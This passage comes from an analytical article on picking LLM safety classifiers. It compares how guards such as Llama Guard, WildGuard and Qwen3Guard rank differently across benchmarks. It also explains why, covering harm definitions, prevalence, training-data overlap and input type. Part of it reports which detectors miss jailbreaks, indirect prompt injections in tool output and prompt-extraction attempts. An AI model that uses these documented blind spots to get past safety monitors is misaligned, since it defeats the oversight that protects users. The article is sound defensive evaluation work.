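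So the rule about authors' own models accounts for much of the typical loss on prompts. The rule has good reasons behind it, but a deployer in 2026 can download ExpGuard, and one who trusts its developers' results would face a typical regret below the main figures.

### Older guards on responses

For responses, the pool also includes four guards that judge only answers: MD-Judge, BeaverDam and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. Two of the five response benchmarks, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, were not among the prompt benchmarks. Each SafeRLHF prompt has two answers, and people marked which was safer. Choi and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that each had one safe and one unsafe answer.

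| Chosen by | Guard chosen | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BeaverDam | – | 0 | 28.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| SafeRLHF | BeaverDam | 0 | – | 28.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| HarmBench | HarmBench-Mistral | 14.8 | 19.5 | – | 26.6 | 16.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 5.8 | 7.9 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| WildGuardTest | MD-Judge | 3.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | – |
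| *Best score* | | 89.9 | 72.1 | 86.8 | 83.5 | 76.8 |

All ten regrets above 10 points come from choosing BeaverDam or HarmBench-Mistral. Each scores highest on the benchmark its developers created, and BeaverDam's developers trained it on BeaverTails data. The regret from choosing WildGuard or MD-Judge is at most 7.9 points.

The two zeros are weak evidence that benchmarks agree. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF draw on the same pool of prompts, so they are closer to two versions of one test than to independent tests. For the same reason, BeaverDam's poor results on the other benchmarks count twice in the summary. Dropping SafeRLHF leaves 12 ordered pairs with a median regret of 8.6 points, and half of those pairs still have a regret above 10 points.

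Choosing by a benchmark beats picking at random more clearly here than it did on prompts. A guard picked at random would lose 14.6 points on average, compared with 10.9 for the benchmark leaders.

The figures for guard models alone are safer to use than those that include the four moderation tools, which depend on one doubtful score. OpenAI's service has an F1 of 84.1 on Aegis 2.0 responses, the highest of all 15 classifiers, but only 36.2 on the same benchmark's prompts and between 9.7 and 37.1 on the other four response benchmarks. If the 84.1 is right, the regret on BeaverTails from choosing by Aegis 2.0 is 74.2 points. If it is a mistake, including the four tools doesn't change the regret, because none of them has the highest score on any other response benchmark.

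### From public benchmarks to finance, medicine and law

The public benchmarks cover harms that most readers would recognise. Choi and colleagues also made a test of 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law, in which technical language may hide the harm. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding a high one would mislead someone.

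On this test's prompts, WildGuard has the highest F1 of the seven older guards, at 84.4. It also leads on XSTest and WildGuardTest, so choosing by either gives no regret. The regret is 1.5 points when choosing by Aegis 2.0, 13.3 by HarmBench, 13.9 by ToxicChat and 67.1 by OpenAI Moderation. ShieldGemma, which leads on OpenAI Moderation, misses about nine in ten of this test's harmful prompts.

Aegis-Guard-Defensive performs best on the specialist responses, but it does not rank first on any of the public response benchmarks. Choosing the top guard on one of those benchmarks gives a regret of between 5.8 points (WildGuardTest) and 18.7 points (HarmBench).

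These results again exclude ExpGuard, which scores 93.3 on the prompts and 92.7 on the responses. If ExpGuard is included, the regret from choosing WildGuard for the specialist prompts is 8.9 points instead of zero. However, Choi and colleagues produced ExpGuard's specialist training data and the test with the same method, so other guards had no comparable preparation.

Treating the three subjects as separate benchmarks gives much smaller regrets. On prompts, WildGuard leads in medicine and law and ties with Aegis-Guard-Defensive in finance. The largest regret between subjects is 1.7 points, and it occurs only if one chooses by finance and breaks the tie in favor of Aegis-Guard-Defensive. On responses, Llama Guard 3 is best in medicine, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive is best in finance and law. The regrets there range from zero to 7.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

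### Misses and false alarms

A deployer can't work out from a regret in F1 how many harmful messages will get through. Choi and colleagues report missed harmful messages and false alarms separately, and the next table uses their figures to compare Llama Guard 2 with Aegis-Guard-Defensive.

| Prompts from | Miss rate, Llama Guard 2 | Miss rate, Aegis-Guard-Defensive | False-alarm rate, Llama Guard 2 | False-alarm rate, Aegis-Guard-Defensive |
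|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 11.3% | 36.0% | – | – |
| ToxicChat | 63.0% | 12.4% | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27.4% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 38.9% |
| XSTest | 12.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 35.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34.8% | 12.9% | 7.4% | 35.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 43.5% | 20.7% | 3.2% | 18.6% |

A deployer choosing between only these two guards by HarmBench would pick Llama Guard 2, which misses less there, and would have a regret of 50.6 points on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 2 misses 63 of every 100 harmful prompts in ToxicChat, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive misses about 12. A deployer choosing by ToxicChat would pick Aegis-Guard-Defensive and have a regret of 24.7 points on HarmBench.

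Llama Guard 2 does better on false alarms. On ToxicChat it blocks about 3 of every 100 benign prompts, compared with 12 for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. Aegis-Guard-Defensive's false-alarm rate is also at least four times as high on the other benchmarks with benign prompts. HarmBench has no benign prompts, so a deployer who used it alone would learn nothing about false alarms.

With all seven guards in the pool, WildGuard misses the fewest harmful prompts on all six benchmarks, from 1.3% on HarmBench to 14.9% on WildGuardTest. Anyone who chose by the miss rate on one benchmark would therefore pick WildGuard and have no regret in the miss rate on the other five. For the same guards and benchmarks, the median regret in F1 was 6.7 points.

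The tradeoff is that WildGuard raises more false alarms. It wrongly flags 30.6% of the benign prompts in OpenAI Moderation and 41.2% of those in Aegis 2.0, while the best guards flag 8.2% and 6.5%. XSTest doesn't reveal this problem, because WildGuard flags only 1.2% of its safe prompts. That is the lowest rate of the seven guards, but WildGuard's rate on Aegis 2.0 is the highest. Choosing a guard by its false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore gives a regret of 34.7 points on Aegis 2.0.

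That case is unusually bad. The median regret in the false-alarm rate is 3.0 points across the 20 ordered pairs of the five benchmarks that contain benign prompts.

No guard has the lowest miss rate on every benchmark of response classification. BeaverDam does best on BeaverTails, where it misses 13.3% of harmful responses, but it misses 47.6% on HarmBench, compared with 1.8% for HarmBench's own Llama-based classifier.

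### Newer guards

In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 on five of the seven prompt benchmarks and ties with gpt-oss-safeguard on the other two. It also leads on six of the seven response benchmarks.

| Prompts from | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 77.9 | 83.1 | 50.9 | 74.0 |
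| OpenAI Moderation | 77.5 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 78.5 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 82.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 98.3 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.5 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 85.4 |

A deployer who chooses by ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, WildGuardTest or either version of Aegis has no regret on any of the other prompt benchmarks. Regret arises only when choosing by SimpleSafetyTests or HarmBench, where two guards tie for first place. Breaking either tie in favour of gpt-oss-safeguard loses 9.1 points on ToxicChat. Averaging over the two tied guards gives a regret of 4.6 points, the largest for any pair of benchmarks. The mean regret over all 42 ordered pairs is 0.6 points, compared with 4.9 for a guard picked at random.

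Qwen3GuardTest, which comes from the developers of Qwen3Guard, is the exception among the response benchmarks. The version used here includes the reasoning that models write before an answer. The small Qwen3Guard scores 86.1 on it, and the larger one scores 84.0. Choosing a classifier by any other response benchmark loses 2.1 points on Qwen3GuardTest, and choosing by Qwen3GuardTest loses between 0.2 and 3.0 points on the others.

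The results in other languages are similar. Manohararajah and Thangarasa average the benchmark scores for each of French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, and the larger Qwen3Guard ranks first in all five on both prompts and responses. The averages could hide a reversal on an individual benchmark.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from having one strong model, the larger Qwen3Guard, in a small pool. Without it, the small Qwen3Guard ranks first on four of the seven prompt benchmarks and gpt-oss-safeguard on the other three. Even then, the median regret is 0.5 points and the maximum is 6.5.

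Adding both of Exstill's own guards to the pool would change the regret little. The larger one would score highest on Aegis 2.0 prompts and on the HarmBench and XSTest responses. The maximum regret would stay at 4.6 points on prompts and rise from 3.0 to 3.8 on responses.

#### How the test favours Qwen3Guard

The comparison favors Qwen3Guard in two ways. It uses the 14 English test sets on which Qwen3Guard's developers report results. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the higher F1. Llama Guard 4 has no such label, so its outputs can be read only one way.

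A deployer has to choose one reading before seeing any traffic, and that choice made a large difference in the study by Harsh and colleagues. If the same reading were used on every benchmark, Qwen3Guard's F1 would be the same or lower on each, and some of the zero regrets might rise above zero.

The setup of other guards also matters. Gpt-oss-safeguard did badly in the study by Harsh and colleagues. It did reasonably well in the study by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who gave it a written policy and ran it at medium reasoning effort, with an average F1 of 86.3 on English prompts.

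#### False alarms among the newer guards

Manohararajah and Thangarasa also tested the guards on harmless prompts that sound harmful. They used PHTest and the hard version of OR-Bench, which contains 1,000 such prompts that are especially difficult for models.

| Guard | Average F1, English prompts | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
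| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |

Choosing the larger Qwen3Guard for its F1 gives a regret of 17.0 points in false-alarm rate on PHTest and 71.6 points on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest false-alarm rate on both sets, but also the lowest F1 of the four classifiers on all 14 English test sets.

Conversely, a deployer who picked Llama Guard 4 because it rarely flags harmless prompts would lose 32.2 F1 points on ToxicChat and 18.1 on WildGuardTest. The near-zero regrets for the newer guards therefore apply only to someone who uses F1 both to choose a guard and to judge the result.

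OR-Bench's hard prompts are extreme cases, so 82.2% is not an estimate of how often the larger Qwen3Guard would block ordinary users' requests. The difference on PHTest is in the same direction but much smaller.

### Results that can't be turned into regret

Some published figures look like regret but measure something else. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well guards perform when a platform becomes more or less strict about what it allows. They sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses into five levels of severity. The strict standard counts everything above the lowest level as unsafe, while the loose standard counts only the top two levels.

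Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was highest under the strict standard and fell by 19.2% under the loose one, even though Ding and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each. On responses, it fell by 14.8%. Other guards' scores also dropped. BingoGuard, for example, lost 15.7% on prompts between its best and worst standards. Regret depends on how far a guard is behind the best one under the same standard, so a guard whose own score drops 19% can still be the right choice.

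Artificial Analysis ran 15 models, some in several modes, on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Its selection is more useful to someone deploying a classifier in 2026 than the older guards in Choi and colleagues' tables, because it includes the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. Four of the 15 models come from NVIDIA, its partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

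Its headline ranking weights the three benchmarks equally so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, doesn't dominate. It presents the scores in interactive charts rather than a table, and an average alone isn't enough to calculate regret. A guard that scores 90, 60 and 90 has the same average as one that scores 80 on all three, but the first could be 20 points or more behind the best guard on the second benchmark.

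*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also summarises its results with averages. The paper's new guard, LLaDA-Guard, has the highest average F1 on seven benchmarks kept out of its training. On the same benchmarks, its average area under the precision-recall curve is slightly below the highest. A deployer who ranked guards by average F1 would therefore choose a different model from one who ranked them by average area.

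## Why does the best classifier change from one benchmark to another?

ShieldGemma has the highest F1 of the seven older guards on OpenAI Moderation, but it misses about nine in ten harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law. The guard is the same in both tests, so the cause must be a difference between the tests. Four differences can affect a ranking: what counts as harmful, what share of the items are harmful, how closely the items resemble a guard's training data, and what kind of input the guard receives. Most pairs of benchmarks differ in several of these ways at once, so published scores seldom show how much each one contributes. Knowing which differences are involved still helps deployers, because changing a guard's threshold is easy and helps with some of them far more than with others.

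### Different definitions of harm

Developers train a guard on examples labelled according to a policy, and a benchmark's labels follow a policy too. Where the two policies differ, the guard loses points for doing what its developers intended.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts: 300 that everyone considers harmful, 600 that everyone considers harmless, and 100 requests for erotic fiction. A strict guard flags the fiction, a lenient guard lets it through, and both classify the other 900 prompts correctly. If the benchmark counts the fiction as harmful, the strict guard has an F1 of 100 and the lenient one 85.7. If it counts the fiction as harmless, the scores swap. Choosing the better guard under either labeling therefore gives a regret of 14.3 points under the other, although the guards agree on 90% of the prompts and each follows its own policy perfectly.

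In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 general language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark by what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They looked for disagreement by calculating, for every pair of benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order.

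They left out four benchmarks on which the top models scored little better than the median model, and four on which the ranking depended on whether a model answered in the required format. On the remaining 48, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For refusal, bias and "safety detection", many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The gap in average correlation between capabilities and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so weak early models don't explain it.

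Desai and colleagues also tried to predict the models' answers to individual items, using either a single ability score per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions both for safety benchmarks with the same label and for capability benchmarks with the same label, but the improvement was about 2.7 times as large for the safety benchmarks.

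Safety detection, where a model has to classify text, is the label closest to what a safety classifier does. It covers only three benchmarks, and their definitions differ widely. One, the first version of Aegis, follows NVIDIA's content safety policy. Another, Civil Comments, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. An insult can easily be toxic in Civil Comments but acceptable under a policy about dangerous requests.

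Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Benchmarks on which another language model grades the answers ranked the 53 models similarly, even when the benchmarks had different labels. Sharing this grading method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a label did. Desai and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark bad, because a concept like safety may have several parts that vary independently. They tested chat models, which may not behave like guards.

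*Poly-Guard*, also called GuardSet-X, tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples. The examples are based on over 1,000 specific rules taken from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains. Language models wrote examples that break each rule, along with safe examples on the same topics.

The table below gives the guard with the highest F1 in each domain and the scores of three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. It shows only one subdomain each for social media and human resources, and it splits general regulation into its two parts.

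| Domain | Best guard | Its F1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | LLM Guard | 76.8 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| EU AI Act | Granite Guardian 3B | 67.9 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
| GDPR | MD-Judge 2 | 81.7 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Human resources (service firms) | Granite Guardian 5B | 84.6 | 52.5 | 27.4 | 36.3 |
| Finance | Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
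| Law | Granite Guardian 3B | 80.2 | 62.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Education | Granite Guardian 3B | 80.0 | 44.7 | 28.6 | 33.5 |
| Code generation | Granite Guardian 5B | 64.0 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | MD-Judge 2 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Four guards each lead at least one row. LLM Guard, which runs on GPT-4o, has the highest F1 on all three kinds of social media platform but trails the best guard by 17.1 points in education. IBM's Granite Guardian models do best in most of the formal domains, and *Poly-Guard* suggests that IBM's training concentrated on regulated business content.

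In the Llama Guard columns, which cover three models from one developer, Llama Guard 4 scores highest on social media, but Llama Guard 2 scores highest in every other row. Anyone who chose among the three by their social media scores would lose 58.4 points on the GDPR items, where Llama Guard 4 catches only 3.4% of the violations. A plausible explanation is that the newer guards keep more strictly to their own list of harms and treat a breach of data protection law as outside it, though the published scores don't test this. The domains also differ in writing style, so differences in what the guards count as harm may explain only part of the change in ranking.

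### Thresholds and prevalence

The best F1 for code generation among the 19 guards in the table is 64.0. A program that flagged every item would score higher, at 66.7, if half the items are unsafe, as the method of pairing safe and unsafe examples implies.

That figure follows from the definition of F1. Let p be the prevalence. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and, because it flags everything, a precision of p. Therefore:

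F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of what AI agents did. A model reads each record and decides whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7% of the records, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Of the 21 general language models with valid results, five had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

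OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702, only 0.012 above this baseline. It judged 97% of the benign records correctly, the highest share of any model, but missed about 45% of the unsafe ones. Llama 3.1 8B also had an F1 of about 0.70, but it wrongly flagged 96% of the benign records and missed almost none of the unsafe ones. The two models differ much more in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of unsafe and benign records judged correctly. O3-mini scored 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52, while a program that always gives the same answer would score 0.50.

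The metric also affects how closely a ranking follows models' general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with F1 on R-Judge but only 0.16 with the share of benign records judged correctly.

Prevalence can reverse a ranking even when no classifier changes its behaviour. For a classifier with recall r and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

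F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate has little influence when nearly all items are harmful and a large influence when nearly all are benign. The table below shows the size of this effect for each reading of Qwen Guard's "controversial" label. The recall and false-alarm rate are fixed at the values from the study by Harsh and colleagues, and only the prevalence of harmful items changes.

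| Share of items that are harmful | Always "unsafe" | Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 13 | 21 | 40 |
| 30% | 46 | 58 | 58 |
| 54.7% (as in the original study) | 71 | 76 | 61 |
| 100% (as in HarmBench) | 100 | 91 | 64 |

The reading that flags more has the higher F1 when prevalence is above about 30%. Below that, the reading that flags less does better, and its F1 is almost twice as high at ToxicChat's prevalence. Two different guards with these error rates would show the same pattern. Guards that flag readily therefore tend to score higher on benchmarks with mostly harmful items, whatever their quality. At the original study's prevalence, the reading that flags less scores 10 points below a program that flags everything.

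In practice, the same threshold can also produce very different error rates on different data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether prompts were malicious and tried four wordings of its instructions. Depending on the wording, the model caught between 11% and 93% of one type of attack, so rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold. The wording that caught 93% flagged 40.6% of the harmless prompts from one dataset and 91.1% of the harmless emails from another.

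### Resemblance to the training data

A guard usually does better on items that resemble its training examples. Developers train their guards on different data, so each guard has an advantage on different benchmarks. The clearest case among the older guards is BeaverDam, which leads on BeaverTails after being trained on BeaverTails data.

Ordinary testing hides this advantage because researchers often mix several datasets, train on most of the mixture and test on the rest. The test items are not in the training data, but they come from the same datasets.

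Fomin, of the company Zenity, measured the size of the advantage by keeping whole datasets out of training. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly the same, which left 17. In each of 17 rounds, he trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The classifiers were simple statistical models that took as input a language model's internal activations as it processed a prompt.

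His main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with ordinary testing and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt, the number it ranked in the wrong order rose from 4 to 88. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

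Six of the datasets have an official test set, so accuracy can be compared for each source. The two columns use different samples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the same source | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
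| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Fomin suspected that the classifiers were partly recognising a prompt's source dataset, which a separate classifier could identify 96.6% of the time. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for these the source determines the label. But the drop was also large on datasets that contain both kinds, averaging 12.5 points of accuracy across five of them. Fomin also found 14 features of the classifier that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

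The ranking changes because some classifiers lose more performance than others on a new benchmark, as Fomin's results show. He compared three classifiers trained on the same data: one that reads the language model's raw activations, one that reads features extracted from them to be easier to interpret, and a small neural network. The raw-activation classifier has the highest AUC and the highest average accuracy, but it is the sole leader on only three of the 17 held-out datasets. The neural network leads on six, the extracted-feature classifier leads on four, and the other four are ties. The choice of language model matters even more on some datasets. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

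Outsiders can't repeat this experiment with a finished guard, because they would have to retrain it without the dataset in question. They can instead test it on new prompts they write themselves. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table shows accuracy on each set for the nine guards that have separate results for both.

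| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop | Part of the drop due to the mix of prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.7 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
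| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.3 | 24 |

Qwen3Guard ranks first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones, where it trails the best guard by 17.2 points. The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.10.

The last column corrects for a difference between the two sets that is unrelated to training. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that is good at passing harmless prompts but poor at catching harmful ones will lose accuracy from this change alone. The estimated loss is the gap between the guard's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts, multiplied by the 32-point increase in the share of harmful prompts. These estimates are rough because Young's counts of prompts by source don't quite add up.

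Correcting for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts removes nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent 26-point loss on unfamiliar prompts, because a larger share of those prompts are harmful. The mix explains very little of the loss for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

Even so, the results don't prove that the developers of Qwen3Guard trained it on the public prompts. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may differ in style or be harder, and he wrote them himself with a focus on attacks he expected to succeed. The ranking on the new prompts is also a poor guide to which guard is best. The two leaders, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, have the highest false-alarm rates of the ten guards in the full test, 36% and 34%. Because 93% of the new prompts are harmful, a program that flagged everything would have beaten both by more than 40 points.

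### Different kinds of input

Most of the benchmarks so far contain requests that a person might type into a chatbot. A guard for an agent also has to read emails, web pages and the output of tools, where an attacker may have planted instructions (indirect prompt injection). The surrounding text and the user's own request are often harmless, so a guard that looks for dangerous topics may find nothing to flag.

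Fomin compared his own classifier with three existing systems on several kinds of input. The existing systems were PromptGuard 2, Meta's small classifier for detecting attacks on language models; Llama Guard, Meta's general safety guard; and Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act as a judge. Fomin tested his classifier on datasets left out of its training. The first four rows give the share of malicious prompts that each system caught.

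| Input | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| *Benign prompts flagged* | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

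A different classifier performs best on each of the four kinds of attack. A deployer who chose by performance on harmful requests would pick Llama Guard, which misses almost three quarters of the indirect injections. The judge's detection rate drops even further, from 85.8% on harmful requests to 7.1% on indirect injections.

The two Meta classifiers have no scores on attacks against agents that call tools, because they can't take descriptions of the agent's tools as input. The judge caught 21.5% of those attacks, and Fomin's classifier caught 91.5%.

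Fomin also tested two detectors made for prompt injection, and both had serious weaknesses. ProtectAI's caught only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of the benign ones.

These systems differ in both training data and design, so the table can't show that the kind of input is the only cause. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) removed the difference in training data by training all their detectors on the same prompts. The detectors ranged from a simple model based on word and word-pair frequencies to fine-tuned versions of the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

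They then tested the detectors on prompts from the same sources and on three other sets. One combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. Another combines injection attacks with harmless prompts chosen because they contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". The third is the Qualifire benchmark, a larger and more balanced set of injections.

The best detector changed from set to set. The fine-tuned language models did best on prompts from the training sources and on the HarmBench set. The simple word-frequency model was competitive on the set with misleading harmless prompts, which is a little surprising because those prompts should mislead a model that relies on vocabulary. Akinrele and Gowda also added hand-written rules to detect attempts to override earlier instructions, which gave small gains in some settings. Each test set changes both the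 attacks and the harmless prompts, so the study doesn't show which of the two matters more.

Benchmarks for agents can differ in what the model has to do as well as in what it reads. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge, where the model judges a record of another agent's actions, with two benchmarks where the model is the agent. InjecAgent tests whether the model follows instructions planted in tool output, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Among the 18 models with results on all three benchmarks, a different model scored best on each.

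| Model | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent, resistance to attacks | AgentHarm, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

A team that chose the model with the best AgentHarm safety score as its judge would get Llama 3.1 8B, which is barely better than chance at recognising unsafe behaviour. Its high score may not reflect caution, because AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completes. A model that fails because it is not capable enough gets the same credit as one that refuses.

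The evidence suggests that how well a model judges safety does little to predict how safely it acts, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the share of benign R-Judge records judged correctly, which suggested a trade-off, but they had only seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### What a new threshold can repair

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms but leaves the order of the scored items unchanged. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) formalizes this limit for guards that check an agent's actions before they happen. For any given information about an action and any maximum miss rate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve, whatever the threshold. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Better information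 about the action can lower that rate.

Differences in prevalence are therefore the easiest to deal with. In the Qwen Guard example, switching to the reading that flags less would raise F1 from 21 to 40 on data with ToxicChat's prevalence, with no retraining. The deployer needs some labelled examples from the target data to know whether to switch. A fair comparison also requires adjusting each guard's threshold, since a better guard may rank below a worse one if its default threshold suits the benchmark less well.

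When benchmarks define harm differently, whether adjusting the guard's threshold helps depends on how the definitions differ. If one benchmark is just stricter than another about the same harms, a lower threshold may be enough. However, in the study by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell even with a threshold adjusted for each standard. Some of that fall may be due to the smaller share of items that count as unsafe under a loose standard. If the definitions cover different harms, adjusting the threshold helps only if the guard already scores violations higher than permitted content. The published results don't show whether Llama Guard 4 does so on the GDPR items, because they include only its final labels. A guard that accepts a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, offers a more direct remedy, because the deployer can describe the missing harm.

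A new threshold can't undo most kinds of damage from unfamiliar data. The AUC already takes every threshold into account, so no single threshold would have brought Fomin's classifiers back to 0.996. But Fomin calculated the AUC of 0.912 by pooling the scores from all 17 rounds. If scores were generally higher on some datasets than on others, the pooled AUC would be low even if each classifier ranked the examples in its own dataset well. A separate threshold for each dataset could recover that part of the loss. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between rounds, but doesn't say how much of the 8.4-point loss separate thresholds would recover.

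On a new kind of input, a classifier with a lower threshold detects somewhat more attacks but also flags more benign prompts. The figures for Fomin's classifier in the comparison above use a threshold of 0.9. At 0.5, it catches 66.7% of indirect injections instead of 53.1%, but it flags 6.8% of benign prompts instead of 3.7%. Changing the threshold can't help a guard that never receives the relevant information, such as the tool descriptions that PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard can't read.

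Even a well-chosen threshold may not work as well once an agent is running. Ray shows that a guarantee about the miss rate, based on a sample of violations, holds in deployment only if the violations there are statistically interchangeable with those in the sample, a condition that a different benchmark or a new kind of attack can easily break. An agent may also try another action when one is blocked, so error rates measured on stored records of an agent working without a guard may be wrong for the same agent with one.

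## How much of the measured regret is noise?

The differences between benchmarks described so far cause real regret. Some regret would appear even without these differences, because a benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of items. Another sample of items from the same source would change every classifier's score slightly.

Measured regret overstates true regret on average because scores on the target benchmark are noisy. The best target score tends to be too high, since it is the highest of several noisy scores. The chosen classifier's target score doesn't have this bias, because the deployer chose the classifier using other items. Noise on the selection benchmark can also put a weaker classifier first, and a deployer who picks it really does lose performance.

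### Ten equally good classifiers

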